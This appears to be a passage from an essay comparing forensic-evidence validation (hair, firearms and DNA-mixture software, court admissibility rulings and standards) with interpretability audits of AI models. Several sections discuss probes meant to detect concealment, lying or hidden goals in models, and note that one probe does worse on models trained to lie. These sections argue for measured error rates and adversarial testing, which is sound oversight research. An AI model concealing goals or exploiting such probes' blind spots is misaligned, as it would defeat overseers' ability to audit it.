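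The reviewers counted three types of error. Some examiners stated or implied that a hair could have come from only one person. Some attached a probability to the association, although nobody had reliable figures for how common the hair's features were. Others cited the number of cases they had worked on and matches they had made as evidence that this match was right.

The 96 percent figure measures errors in the examiners' testimony. A hair may have come from the defendant even if the examiner had no basis for saying so. The figure also doesn't mean that 96 percent of the convictions were wrong, because juries usually had other evidence. But even examiners who had compared the hairs correctly misled juries about what the comparison could establish.

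Scientific bodies have since recommended more modest language for fingerprints, as Swofford and Champod (2022) describe in *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*. In 2012 an expert group told examiners not to claim or imply that a print could have come from only one person. The US Army's crime laboratory stopped using "identification" in 2015. In 2017 the American Association for the Advancement of Science objected to both "match" and "identification", because such words "imply more than the science can sustain". A 2018 draft national standard kept "identification" but redefined it as an expression of how strongly the evidence favours a common source.

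Most fingerprint examiners have not followed the Army's example. Swofford and Champod acknowledge that lay people often find statements of probability harder to interpret than a definite conclusion. The official commentary on the 2023 version of Rule 702 advises experts who use subjective methods not to claim absolute certainty or "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", and some judges have set their own limits.

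Interpretability findings are easy to overstate in the same way, by presenting a class claim as an individual one. An auditor may report that a model's activity resembled that of models trained to deceive. This is a class claim, and activity produced by reading a spy novel may belong to the same class. To make the individual claim that the model was trying to deceive this user, the auditor needs evidence that the method can distinguish attempted deception from reading about it. An auditor who adds that the tool has "worked well on our last 40 models" repeats the hair examiners' third error, unless someone independently knew the truth about those models.

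### One finding at four strengths

The hair review was possible because its partners had agreed on which statements the science could support. Auditors could draw up a similar list for interpretability. Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 test transcripts through a sparse autoencoder and finds that feature 2,217, labelled "concealment", is active in three of them. In all three, the user had asked for a spy story. The auditor could report this at four strengths:

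| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Feature 2,217 was active in three of 10,000 transcripts." | The model version, autoencoder, threshold and transcripts, so that someone else can repeat the count |
| "Three of the transcripts involved the idea of concealment." | A blind test of the label on new text, counting both the passages where the feature is active without concealment and those where it misses concealment |
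| "The model concealed nothing from users in these transcripts." | The feature's sensitivity on transcripts in which this model, or a very similar one, is known to have concealed something from a user |
| "The model has no hidden goal." | High sensitivity across many independent known-answer models with varied goals, evidence that this carries over to goals nobody planted, and a justified starting probability |

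The feature's label can lead readers to infer the third statement from the second. A feature may respond reliably to stories about concealment but stay inactive while the model itself hides something, so a test on spy novels can't support a claim about the model's honesty. Even a feature with a small miss rate could also miss a few cases among 10,000 transcripts.

The transcripts cannot establish that the model has no hidden goal, because it could have one that none of the 10,000 conversations gave it a reason to pursue. No published interpretability method has the evidence in the last row of the table. If a method had found the hidden goal in eight of ten independent known-answer models, an auditor could say that the method found no sign of one here, and that it might miss about half of the hidden goals in models like those ten.

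## Passing an audit standard without showing accuracy: DNA-mixture software

A published standard could specify what evidence auditors need before they make each kind of claim. American crime laboratories already have such a standard for probabilistic genotyping software, which calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample supports the claim that a particular person contributed to it. This is the closest forensic parallel to auditing an AI system, because the laboratory has to test a complex program, often written by outsiders, and then rely on its results in cases where nobody knows the true answer.

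### How the software weighs a mixture

Laboratories can now get a DNA profile from a few skin cells, so they often detect DNA from several people in one sample. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), NIST's review of the subject, compares such a sample to fingerprints that several people left on top of one another. Laboratories copy the DNA before they measure it. When there is very little DNA, copying can miss some fragments by chance, and stray fragments can appear. Copying also creates by-products that look like DNA from a minor contributor. Because people share many of the same variants, analysts often can't be sure how many people contributed.

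The older statistic that PCAST rejected assumed that all of every contributor's DNA fragments had been detected. Probabilistic genotyping software instead allows for missing and stray fragments. It considers many possible combinations of profiles and weights each one by how well it explains the measurements. More advanced programs also use the strength of each signal, which reflects the amount of DNA. The result is a likelihood ratio, such as the probability of the measurements if the suspect and two unknown people contributed, divided by their probability if three unknown people did.

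The analyst supplies many of the calculation's inputs, including the number of contributors, the minimum signal strength for counting a fragment, and the two hypotheses. In a textbook example using only two places in the genome, the same data gave a ratio of 4,143 if the analyst assumed the victim had contributed. The ratio was 1,144 without that assumption and with a correction for shared ancestry, and 8 if the alternative contributor was the suspect's untested brother.

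None of these is the correct answer, because Butler and colleagues conclude that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio. Researchers can still check whether the ratios are right as a group. If they are well calibrated, people who did not contribute should rarely get high ones:

P(ratio ≥ *x* for a non-contributor) ≤ 1/*x*

A laboratory can test how often DNA-mixture software gives non-contributors a likelihood ratio of 1,000 or more by running several thousand non-contributors through it. Testing a ratio of one billion directly would take more than a billion comparisons, and the programs can report far higher ratios.

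Two programs can also disagree about the same sample. Butler and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which the likelihood ratios from STRmix and TrueAllele, the leading programs in the United States, differed by a factor of 10,000 or more in 40 of 152 comparisons. Most of the differences would not have changed the conclusion, but 14 of the 152 might have. For one four-person mixture with a degraded minor contributor, TrueAllele's ratio supported the person's absence by a factor of more than ten million, while STRmix's supported their presence by a factor of more than a million.

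### A verdict limited to the conditions tested

PCAST approved some programs for three-person mixtures, but only if the minor contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the intact DNA and the total amount exceeded the method's minimum. It did not declare the software valid or invalid as a whole. In its 2017 addendum, PCAST gave the general rule behind this verdict, that a study establishes a method's validity only within the range of problems it tested.

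Those bounds matter because the program will also produce a number for a five-person mixture in which the suspect supplied 3 percent of the DNA, and that number looks just like one from an easy sample. Errors and disagreements are concentrated in samples with many contributors or little DNA, so good results on easy samples are weak evidence of accuracy on hard ones.

In its comments on the report, STRmix questioned the scientific basis for the three-person, 20 percent limit and pointed to published studies. It hoped that a fuller survey would quickly widen the range. PCAST had written that the range was "likely to grow", in a passage quoted in the D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences' *SAB Statement in Response to PCAST Report*. PCAST set the limit where it thought the published evidence ended, and the software may not start to fail until well beyond that point.

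In NIST's December 2024 review, Butler and colleagues call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for mixtures, but they treat its reliability as a matter of degree that depends on the sample, and they do not replace PCAST's limit with a wider one. To judge the result in a particular case, an expert needs to see how the method performed on known samples of similar complexity.

NIST's reviewers had planned to assess reliability from public data. They gave up partly because there is no true likelihood ratio to compare a result with. They also found that the public data lacked the detail an outsider would need. Several laboratories invited them to inspect validation studies in private, but they declined because readers would have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories and still could not have checked the data. Readers of METR's redacted October study of Anthropic are in much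 the same position.

Proficiency tests don't supply the missing evidence of accuracy, because most use simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA. In one harder test, a four-person mixture with missing fragments, participants estimated three to five contributors. Their likelihood ratios ranged from about 100 to 10²⁸, and they made seven false exclusions.

Accreditation doesn't show that a method is accurate either. Under the FBI's quality rules, auditors answer yes, no or not applicable to questions such as whether a laboratory has carried out accuracy and mixture studies. Butler and colleagues point out that this process has no way to assess how reliable the method proved to be.

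### What ASB 018 requires

The American Academy of Forensic Sciences created a standards board in 2015, largely because the 2009 review had called for forensic standards. In 2020 the board published ASB 018, a standard for validating probabilistic genotyping software. Each laboratory must run its own validation study before using the software in casework. Among other things, the study must:

- address accuracy, sensitivity, specificity (how well the software excludes non-contributors) and precision (how much its answer varies when someone repeats the analysis);
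- include samples of known composition that represent the laboratory's intended casework, among them some with degraded or scarce DNA;
- evaluate the inputs that analysts choose, and consider the effect of assuming too many or too few contributors.

These topics are sensible, and several overlap with PCAST's criteria. But the standard sets no minimum accuracy or sample size, and it doesn't require a laboratory to say beforehand which results it would consider unacceptable.

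*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard with five validation reports totaling more than 280 pages. Two came from New York City's medical examiner, and one each from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office and the Maryland State Police. All five covered versions of STRmix. STRmix's makers say 91 American laboratories use it, so roughly 100 such reports probably exist, but these five were the only ones in the public repository the researchers searched.

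The researchers read each "shall" requirement in ASB 018 as permissively as they could. The standard requires "sufficient" studies of variability, for example, and they accepted any test with at least two samples that captured one source of variation. On this reading all five reports complied, although only Maryland's claims to and three predate the standard. Laboratories could apparently meet the standard without changing what they already did.

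### How a laboratory can comply without showing accuracy

Some laboratories tested the software without the analyst who normally operates it. In New York's 2021 study, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software missed some true contributors as a result. Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number, which analysts don't know in real cases. The New York laboratory also predicted that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain wrong results, but it did not test whether analysts do.

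The makers of the software may have done some of the work themselves. A memo in the Colorado report says ESR, the organisation behind STRmix, submitted the summary and data files. ASB 018 doesn't rule this out, because most of its requirements cover what a study must include rather than who must carry it out.

The test samples were often easier than casework. Mixtures from relatives are common in real cases and more likely to produce false positives. Colorado and Maryland made some for their tests, but the other three reported only "varying" amounts of shared DNA. All five tested accuracy on single-person samples, although the standard also allows simple two-person mixtures. In its earlier study, New York artificially degraded one single-person sample and checked only whether the software still identified the true source, so the test could not reveal a false positive.

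Sample sizes varied widely, and no report explained why its own was large enough. New York's 2021 study of sensitivity and specificity used 40 five-person mixtures, and Maryland's used 17. Even with no failures in 17 independent mixtures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would be 16 percent, compared with 7 percent for 40. Maryland used a single four-person mixture to measure precision with complex samples. Palm Beach relied partly on its tests of an earlier version of the software.

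No laboratory set a minimum accuracy that the software had to reach. Maryland reported false positive rates of up to 1.3 percent and false negative rates of up to 16 percent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". New York's first report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". This is partly right, because a non-contributor may happen to share many variants with the real contributors, and a correctly calculated ratio will then sometimes wrongly indicate that this person contributed. But a defendant still needs to know how often this happens with samples like the one in the case.

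Jin and colleagues consider the lack of limits on the software's use especially serious. According to an official factsheet, validation should establish the range of DNA profiles on which a program works effectively. The standard mentions limitations but doesn't define them or require laboratories to state any. None of the five reports used the errors it found to rule out a type of sample. Colorado told its analysts to "exhibit caution". Some laboratories treat likelihood ratios near 1 as inconclusive, and one does so for anything from 0.001 to 1,000. This catches weak false positives but not strong ones.

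A laboratory can pass the standard without showing accuracy largely because the standard uses verbs such as "address" and "consider", and because the laboratory can meet its requirements one at a time. For example, it can measure sensitivity in one experiment and change the number of contributors in another, without measuring how assuming the wrong number affects sensitivity.

The permissive reading shows what the standard's wording allows, but a strict accreditor might reject some of these reports. The researchers had to infer the standard's goals because the board had not stated them clearly. Two of the five often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. The study also doesn't show that STRmix is inaccurate. A program can be very accurate even if its validation report doesn't demonstrate it, but a court that has only the report can't tell whether the program is accurate.

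### Compliance as an argument in court

One of the *Daubert* factors is whether standards control how practitioners use a method, so compliance counts in a program's favour. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a federal court in Pennsylvania found that the government had shown a genotyping program complied with the relevant standards, including those of the academy's board. The court held that this favoured admitting the evidence. That may be a fair application of the factor, but compliance is no evidence of the program's error rate, which is a separate factor.

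Other courts have considered whether samples fell within the range that the laboratory had established in its own validation. Jin and colleagues cite *United States v. Ortiz* (2024) and *United States v. Johnston* (2025), in which federal courts excluded results because the samples fell outside that range. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), a court considered similar issues and admitted some results but excluded others.

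These cases give laboratories an incentive not to state clear limits, because the defence can use stated limits to argue for excluding any sample beyond them. A laboratory that states no limits can still cite its compliance with ASB 018.

### Source code and adversarial testing

Some genotyping programs are open source and others are proprietary. Several groups have argued that defence lawyers should be able to examine the source code, but some courts have rejected that argument for TrueAllele. Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, think that access to the code is useful but not enough. An expert reading it may find programming mistakes or confirm that the program implements the statistical model its makers describe, but measuring how often the program is wrong requires running it on samples with known answers.

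Published validation studies do involve running the software, but its makers often help write them. The chief executive of the company that makes TrueAllele is a co-author of seven of eight TrueAllele studies that Abebe and colleagues discuss, and is thanked for guidance in the eighth. The makers have an interest in which samples the studies include, though their involvement doesn't make the results wrong.

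Abebe and colleagues therefore propose that defence lawyers choose the tests, selecting a family of inputs relevant to the case and a measure of performance, such as how often the software wrongly includes someone as a contributor. If the real contributor might be the defendant's brother, they could ask for mixtures that contain DNA from one of two brothers and count how often the software implicates the other. An error rate from deliberately hard samples would not apply to casework in general, but it could be more useful to the jury than an average over easy samples, provided the defence explains how it chose the hard ones.

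Defence lawyers may not get the chance to run such tests. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024) reports the experiences of 17 people in American public defence with forensic software. Several were frustrated that prosecutors and software companies had withdrawn the evidence once a judge allowed rigorous scrutiny. A withdrawal may help that defendant, but the software goes untested and the prosecution can use it in the next case.

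### Writing a standard that a method can fail

Suppose a standard for interpretability audits said that an auditor "shall address the sensitivity" of any probe used to clear a model. An auditor could comply by testing the probe on two models where the right answer is known, missing the hidden goal in one, and describing the result as expected. The standard could instead require the auditor to state, before testing, the highest acceptable miss rate for the purpose at hand, and not to clear the model if the upper bound on the probe's miss rate is higher. The EU code and California's SB 53 contain no such requirement.

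The test should also cover everything the auditor does. If a probe's developers choose its threshold for the test but an auditor chooses it in practice, the measured rate may not apply, just as Maryland's results obtained using the true number of contributors may not apply to its casework.

An auditor who chooses the test cases can pick hidden goals that the tool easily finds. A standard could give that choice to people who want the method to fail, such as an outside team that trains its own known-answer models and doesn't reveal how. In criminal courts, defence lawyers have a duty to look for weaknesses, but nobody has that duty in an AI audit unless the standard or a contract assigns it.

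Auditors should have to publish the failures and state the limits on use that follow from them. The "did you lie?" probe did much worse on models trained to lie than on models that lied because of a prompt. An auditor could report both results and state that a low score from this probe does not show that a model is honest if it might have learned to lie in training. The five laboratories left such limits out, and to prevent this the standard would have to treat a report without them as incomplete.

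Outsiders need enough detail to repeat the analysis. Butler and colleagues list 14 items that laboratories should release for each test of genotyping software, including the true and assumed numbers of contributors, the reported ratio and the program's settings. They also describe a checklist from another area of DNA measurement, on which researchers must say where they reported each item or why they left it out. An interpretability audit could use a similar list that includes the model version, layer, threshold, transcripts and every score.

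Developers will often refuse to release a model's weights, so outsiders won't be able to repeat the whole analysis. A developer could still accept new transcripts and known-answer models from outsiders, run the auditor's code on them and return the scores. Outsiders could then measure the error rate without seeing the weights, although they would have to trust the developer not to change the code.

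## How courts responded, and why most kept admitting the evidence

When a prosecutor offers a firearms examiner's testimony, the judge can admit it, exclude it, or admit it with limits on what the examiner may say. Most judges still admit it, though more of them now set limits. In *Abruquah and the Uncertain Future of Forensic Feature-Comparison Evidence*, Stuckey (2025) found only one American court that had excluded firearms identification completely, and a later judge in that court undid the ruling within two years.

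### Admissibility and weight

The judge decides whether the jury hears the evidence (admissibility), and the jury decides how far to believe it (weight). *Daubert* required judges to assess whether an expert's method is reliable. But the Supreme Court also wrote in that decision that cross-examination, opposing evidence and careful jury instructions are the right way to attack "shaky but admissible" evidence. Judges who doubted a method could therefore admit the evidence and let the jury decide how far to trust it.

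Jurors are badly placed to resolve doubts about forensic evidence. Skene (2018) points out in *Up to the Courts* that an examiner's decisive step is a private judgment based on experience jurors don't share, so cross-examination is unlikely to expose its weak points. In Skene's view, error-rate studies can help jurors where cross-examination can't, because they put a method's limits in terms a lay person can use.

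Judges have sometimes kept that information from the jury too. In *State v. Mills* (2021), a Missouri appeals court saw no need for a hearing on reliability. It also let the trial judge keep out the contents of the 2009 and 2016 reviews, although the defence could still ask the examiner about flaws in general. In 2024, a federal judge in Florida excluded the defence's expert on the method's validity, according to a database kept by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. If a judge leaves reliability to the jury and the jury never hears an error rate, no one has properly assessed whether the method is reliable.

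Appeals seldom fix this, because appeals courts mostly ask whether the trial judge made a reasonable choice. In 2020, one federal appeals court upheld a conviction after the trial judge had seen PCAST's report but not treated it as decisive. The appeals court held that this choice was within the trial court's "set of options".

### Citing earlier cases

In *People v. Jennings* (1911), the Illinois Supreme Court became the first American appeals court to approve fingerprint identification. It relied on encyclopedias, books on police work and the witnesses' experience. Nobody properly measured examiners' accuracy for another hundred years. Meanwhile, past approval became a reason to keep admitting the evidence. Stuckey notes that a federal appeals court in 2009 counted the technique's use for "almost a century" in its favor.

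Firearms evidence met more resistance at first. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (Garrett, Tucker and Scurich, 2024) collects more than 300 rulings going back to the 1870s. In 1923 the Illinois Supreme Court called a police officer's claim to know which revolver had fired a bullet "preposterous", when perhaps thousands of others had the same rifling.

Major Calvin Goddard, who promoted the comparison microscope, changed judges' minds about firearms identification. In *Evans v. Commonwealth* (1929), Kentucky's highest court approved his testimony that one test shot had been enough to identify the defendant's pistol. The court treated the testimony as ordinary opinion, like a witness saying that something smelled of gasoline, and did not examine whether the method worked.

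Other courts then cited *Evans* instead of giving reasons. In 1947 Alabama's highest court declined to explain why such testimony was admissible, saying it had already stated the principles so often. Garrett and colleagues checked the earlier opinions the court had in mind, and none contained the reasoning.

After *Daubert*, some judges treated the long history of firearms matching as a reason not to examine it closely. One in New York wrote in 2002 that he could only imagine how many convictions rested partly on firearms matches, and did not think the Supreme Court had meant to call the whole field into question. In 2007 a judge in California found it significant that defendants could cite no case in the United States where a false identification had been used to convict someone. This reasoning has the same flaw as the FBI's "one error in 11 million", because it leaves out mistakes that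 nobody has discovered. At the time, Anthony Hinton was on death row in Alabama because an examiner had linked six bullets to a revolver from his house. He was freed in 2015, after almost thirty years.

Kentucky's courts can take judicial notice of firearms identification, which means accepting its reliability as settled without a hearing. According to an order from the New Jersey Courts, a trial judge felt "bound by controlling precedent" to deem it reliable, even after a detailed hearing. Precedent also protected bitemark identification. As late as June 2020, a New Jersey appeals court remarked that no American court had ever excluded it.

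### Firearms in court, 2005 to 2023

In *United States v. Green* (2005), Judge Nancy Gertner acknowledged that precedent influenced her decision to admit firearms testimony she doubted. The examiner wanted to testify that shell casings matched a gun "to the exclusion of every other firearm in the world". Gertner called that conclusion extraordinary, because he had no database to consult and conceded repeatedly that he relied mainly on his own judgment. But every court since *Daubert* had admitted such testimony, and she expected appeals courts to reject a decision to exclude it. She let him describe the similarities he saw but barred him from testifying that they ruled out all other guns.

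Three years later Judge Jed Rakoff asked another examiner for the method's error rate. The examiner replied that it was zero, because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted". Rakoff let him say only that a match was "more likely than not".

In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a murder case in the local trial court of Washington, D.C., a defence expert raised the problem of inconclusive answers, which no court had considered before. Judge Edelman found a compelling case against counting them as correct. He also found that most of the studies had appeared in the examiners' own journal, whose reviewers all belonged to the examiners' association. The examiner had concluded that the defendant's pistol fired a casing from the scene, but Edelman let the examiner testify only that the pistol could not be excluded as its source.

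A later case before Edelman showed that such scrutiny could uncover problems in a laboratory's work. The city's crime laboratory had reported that one gun fired the casings at two killings. Prosecutors, perhaps expecting a skeptical judge, asked independent examiners to check, and they concluded that two guns had been used. The laboratory's own examiners then agreed, but its managers reported the result as inconclusive. The accrediting body suspended the laboratory in 2021, and its firearms unit was still closed when Garrett and colleagues wrote.

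In *United States v. Adams*, an Oregon federal court imposed a tighter limit (Mosman, 2020). The examiner could describe class characteristics, such as the caliber, the shape of the firing pin and the twist of the barrel's grooves, but could not say that the casings matched the defendant's gun. The court held that matching had no objective standard and so was not a scientific inquiry.

Federal appeals courts were more accepting. Two upheld the admission of firearms identification, in *United States v. Perry* (2022) and *United States v. Hunt* (2023). The trial judge in *Hunt* had declined to require black-box studies and had let the examiners claim "a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty". The appeals court stressed that PCAST had left admissibility to judges and had not called for excluding all firearms evidence. Both points are true, but they don't make up for the studies that PCAST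 found missing.

Maryland's Supreme Court went the other way by four votes to three in *Abruquah v. State*. Chief Justice Fader (2023) wrote the majority opinion. In Maryland an examiner may now say that marks on a bullet are consistent or inconsistent with a known gun, but not that the gun fired it. The majority gave several reasons:

- Counting even one of the three kinds of inconclusive answer as an error would raise the false positive rate in the second Ames study from 0.7 to about 10 percent.
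- Examiners' accuracy in that study differed widely between two brands of pistol, and the gun in this case was a revolver of a third brand.
- The examiner had not compared other guns from the same production run, so he could not tell which marks were particular to this one.

Justice Gould's dissent is the best judicial defence of the method. He saw no evidence that examiners in the studies had avoided hard questions. Counting only conclusive answers, as PCAST did, keeps the error rates below 5 percent. When examiners changed an answer on a second look, the new answer was usually closer to the truth. Gould also showed that much of the disagreement between examiners disappears if all inconclusive answers count as one category. Even then, two examiners agreed on only 55 percent of the bullet sets from different guns.

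Stuckey finds Gould persuasive on error rates but still thinks the majority was right, because the association's method doesn't specify which marks examiners should use or how many must agree. That argument seems weaker than it looks, since fingerprint examiners also lack a common threshold and their method still passed PCAST's review. The low agreement between firearms examiners is a better argument for Maryland's limit. Few judges have addressed it, probably because *Daubert* mentions error rates but not consistency.

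In *People v. Winfield* (2023), a trial judge in Cook County, Illinois, excluded firearms identification evidence outright. After a long hearing, the judge put its value at a "big zero" and did not let the examiner testify to any match. The state asked for reconsideration, arguing that the court should never have held a hearing on general acceptance. Judge Coleman (2024) vacated the ruling on 18 December 2024. She held that firearms identification was generally accepted and admissible, and barred only the phrase "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty".

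### Rulings since 2024

Courts have continued to split, partly over how to weigh newer studies. In April 2024 a Connecticut judge considered 21 peer-reviewed studies published since PCAST's report, accepted that inconclusive results need not count as errors, and let examiners testify to a "reasonable degree of certainty". The same month, the D.C. court that had decided *Tibbs* admitted firearms identification because later black-box studies met PCAST's design criteria. But in September a Maryland appeals court considered 19 additional studies and kept the state's ban because none had tested whether examiners' answers were repeatable or reproducible.

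Maryland's courts have enforced the ban even when the defence had not asked for a hearing on the method. In July 2025 they reversed two defendants' convictions on that basis. A month later they allowed testimony that bullets and casings from two shootings were "consistent with each other", so the ban covers testimony that names the gun but still permits much other testimony.

In *State v. Adams*, Egan (2025) reversed the Oregon convictions of the same man whose federal case Mosman had heard, because the state had not shown that the association's method was scientifically valid. In a later opinion, the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) quoted the ruling's concern that each examiner has a different error rate, which leaves a court unable to ensure that the evidence persuades jurors for good reasons. The state's justice department planned to ask Oregon's Supreme Court to review the ruling, according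 to Trellis' *Oregon Court Ruling Questions Reliability of Gun Casing Forensics*. Tookey (2025) cited *Adams* in a double murder case with the same type of evidence but affirmed the convictions.

In 2025, Colorado's Court of Appeals upheld a match partly because the examiner had admitted that his conclusion was subjective. The court reasoned that this admission made his opinion "qualified", unlike the one in *Abruquah*. Such candor is welcome, but jurors learn from it only that the examiner used judgment, not how often that judgment is wrong.

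### Counting the outcomes

The National Institute of Justice's database has 76 entries that involve firearms evidence, decided between 2016 and 2024. They divide as follows:

| Outcome | Entries |
|---|---|
| Admitted, or admission upheld on appeal | 41 |
| Admitted with limits set by the court | 16 |
| Error found or assumed on appeal, but harmless | 5 |
| Conviction reversed, or case sent back for a hearing or new trial | 6 |
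| Evidence or witness excluded | 5 |
| No ruling on the point | 3 |

In seven of the 41 admissions, the examiner had to keep to limits that the prosecution had proposed or accepted. In the five exclusions, no court rejected firearms identification as invalid. Three barred experts testifying for the defence or for a man suing over his arrest. A fourth concerned DNA, and in the fifth the examiner had died and nobody could reconstruct his methods.

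The table probably makes courts look more attentive than they are, because it mostly covers cases in which someone raised PCAST's report. Most defendants plead guilty, often without any hearing on the evidence. On the other hand, the database omits *Winfield* and lists some cases twice.

Garrett and colleagues' collection shows that the scientific reviews made a difference. It contains seven rulings from 1993 to 2000, the years just after *Daubert*, and 188 from 2000 to 2022. More than half of the rulings came after the 2009 review, though legal databases also cover recent years better. By 2022, Garrett and colleagues had found 37 rulings that limited what examiners could say. Judges could ask about error rates from 1993 onwards, but they mostly began to do so after scientists published criticisms and defence lawyers called scientists to explain them.

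### The 2023 amendment

The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 targeted judges who left reliability to the jury. Judge Patrick Schiltz, who chaired the advisory committee, had complained in 2022 that many courts treated the rule's requirements as questions of weight and presumed that expert testimony was admissible. To correct this, the amendment spells out the burden of proof. It also directs judges to the expert's opinion itself, so they can stop an expert who uses a sound method from claiming too much. According to *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments*, unreliable methods and overstated conclusions were the two main concerns judges had raised about firearms evidence.

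Outcomes have not clearly shifted since the amendment took effect. The database has six federal trial rulings on prosecution firearms examiners from that period. Judges admitted the testimony in all six and limited it in five, but in three of those five the limits were the government's own. In the earlier federal criminal cases where a living examiner was to testify, judges limited the testimony in 11 of 19 rulings. Six rulings are too few to tell whether judges have become stricter about wording, and there is no sign in them that judges have become more willing to exclude testimony. This is not very surprising, because the drafters did not intend to change the substance of the law. The strictest rulings came from state courts applying their own standards, and Maryland's came six months before the amendment.

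### Whether modest wording changes verdicts

Admission with limits is a sensible compromise only if jurors respond to the limits. Garrett, Scurich and William Crozier tested this in 2020 by giving mock jurors different versions of a firearms examiner's conclusion. Phrases such as "reasonable scientific certainty" and "more likely than not" did not change how often the jurors convicted. Only the wording from *Tibbs*, that the gun could not be excluded, lowered the conviction rate.

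If real jurors behave the same way, most of the limits that judges spent years refining did nothing for defendants. Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison, and *Judging Firearms Evidence* has a co-author who testified as an expert in *Tibbs*, so the result deserves an independent replication. But it is plausible, because a juror who hears that an expert compared two casings under a microscope and thinks they came from the same gun will probably remember that conclusion better than the limits on how it was worded.

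Telling jurors about errors may work better than softening the expert's conclusion. In an earlier study of fingerprint evidence, Garrett and Gregory Mitchell found that acknowledging that examiners make mistakes could affect jurors. In *United States v. Cloud* (2021), a federal judge in Washington State planned to tell the jury that only three studies met minimum design standards, and that their false positive rates could be as high as 1 in 46, 1 in 200 and 1 in 67. This is close to what PCAST had asked for, but it is rare, because judges have been much more comfortable restricting an expert's words than making the expert explain the method's limits.

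### The government's response

On the day the PCAST report came out, Attorney General Loretta Lynch said that the Justice Department would not adopt the report's recommendations on admissibility and remained confident in forensic science "when used properly". Prosecutors later argued that firearms identification met every *Daubert* factor and that judges had no basis even to limit testimony about it.

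Attorney General Jeff Sessions let the National Commission on Forensic Science, which the Obama administration had set up after the 2009 review, expire in 2017. At its last meeting, the commission voted down proposals for stricter standards on reports and testimony. Sessions replaced it with an adviser and a working group inside the Justice Department, so the department that employs federal prosecutors took over the question of what examiners may say.

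The department did restrict what its examiners may say. They may no longer claim absolute certainty, a zero error rate or, unless a judge or the law requires it, "reasonable scientific certainty". They can still report a fingerprint as a "source identification". Many of the limits that prosecutors now offer to judges come from these rules, which address overstatement without requiring anyone to measure accuracy.

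NIST has carried on some of the scientific work, but slowly and without power over courts. It published its review of bitemarks seven years after PCAST's report and its review of DNA mixtures a year later. The federal government has paid for equipment and faster searches for its national database of ballistic images, but Garrett and colleagues note that it has not sponsored research on how reliable the database's hits are.

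### Gatekeepers for AI

Judges had to rule on a method they could not evaluate. They had usually heard more from its practitioners than from its critics, and they could rely on earlier rulings that had admitted it. Executives who approve an AI release are in much the same position. They depend on their own safety team's account of what a probe can detect, they have a launch date to meet, and the company may have relied on the same tool for the previous model.

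Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The auditors will start without precedents, which is an advantage, but their first reports may become precedents. If the auditors accept interpretability findings without a measured miss rate, the companies can cite that acceptance next year. European officials who read evaluations under the EU's code of practice face a similar risk, since the code sets no maximum error rate.

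METR's reviewers have the expertise to reject a developer's evidence, and they have done so, but they can't stop a release. Judges, who can exclude evidence, usually lack the training to see why they should. In *Tibbs*, scientists called by the defence partly made up for that lack of training. An AI auditor would have to arrange for such critics deliberately.

In *Abruquah*, the Maryland majority based its ruling on the studies it had seen and allowed that better ones could change the result. Auditors could also take this approach when they accept a probe, by listing the tests that justified the decision and requiring new ones when the developer changes the model or the probe.

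## Does the forensic precedent apply to interpretability?

Judges and AI executives both rely on specialists whose methods they cannot evaluate, but that alone doesn't show that the same standard should apply to both. The full argument needs four premises. No published work seems to state it in this form, so what follows is a reconstruction:

1. Courts trusted forensic methods whose accuracy nobody had measured, and some of those methods failed when researchers tested them.
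2. Routine use and official acceptance did not correct this.
3. Interpretability findings share the features that let this happen. They depend on expert judgment, nobody knows the right answer in real cases, their producers have a stake in the result, and the people who rely on them cannot check them.
4. Decisions based on audits need evidence of known accuracy, as trials do.

If all four hold, interpretability findings should not decide audits until someone independent has measured their error rates on representative models.

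The closest published argument is about watermarks, the hidden patterns that let software recognise AI-generated content, rather than interpretability. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) applies the *Daubert* factors and PCAST's report to watermarks. It identifies the error rate as their critical weakness, because evidence with an unstable or unknown error rate is hard to admit in court.

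The history of hair, bitemark and bullet-lead comparison supports the first two premises. But courts also used DNA analysis and fingerprint comparison before anyone had properly measured their accuracy, and both methods later passed PCAST's review. So although the record is a reason to test interpretability methods, it doesn't justify expecting them to fail.

DNA analysis also shows how a field can recover. The New York court that rejected DNA evidence in 1989 held a 15-week hearing, and by the end the experts on both sides agreed that the evidence was unreliable. PCAST partly credited the recovery to molecular biologists who used DNA analysis in medicine and agriculture. Interpretability has a similar community of outside researchers, but they seldom get to test the models that matter most.

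### Judgment that anyone can rerun

Much of the judgment in interpretability goes into choosing settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much those choices can matter. The study had GPT-2 small, an early language model, do a simple task, such as finishing "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom handed a bag to" with the right name. Circuit-discovery software searches the model's 32,491 internal connections for the ones that supposedly produce the answer. The analyst must first make seven choices, including how to disable a connection and how to score the effect.

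Mahale took every option from a published implementation and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the work happens and how many components take part. A company might file a statement like this under the EU's AI Act. The measure of disagreement was the chance that two combinations picked at random give different statements:

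flip rate = 1 − Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

Here *N* is the number of combinations that produced a statement, and *n*ᵢ is the number that produced statement *i*. The flip rate was 73 percent. The most common statement, that the early layers do the work, came from 41 percent of the combinations, and the second most common, that the late layers do it, came from 28 percent. If exactly one of the nine statements is right, at most 41 percent of these defensible analyses were correct.

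This is poor reproducibility by PCAST's definition. Mahale proposes that companies file such a statement only if a large enough share of defensible analyses agree on it. The lowest threshold in the study was 80 percent, but agreement reached only 73 percent even in a version with two possible statements.

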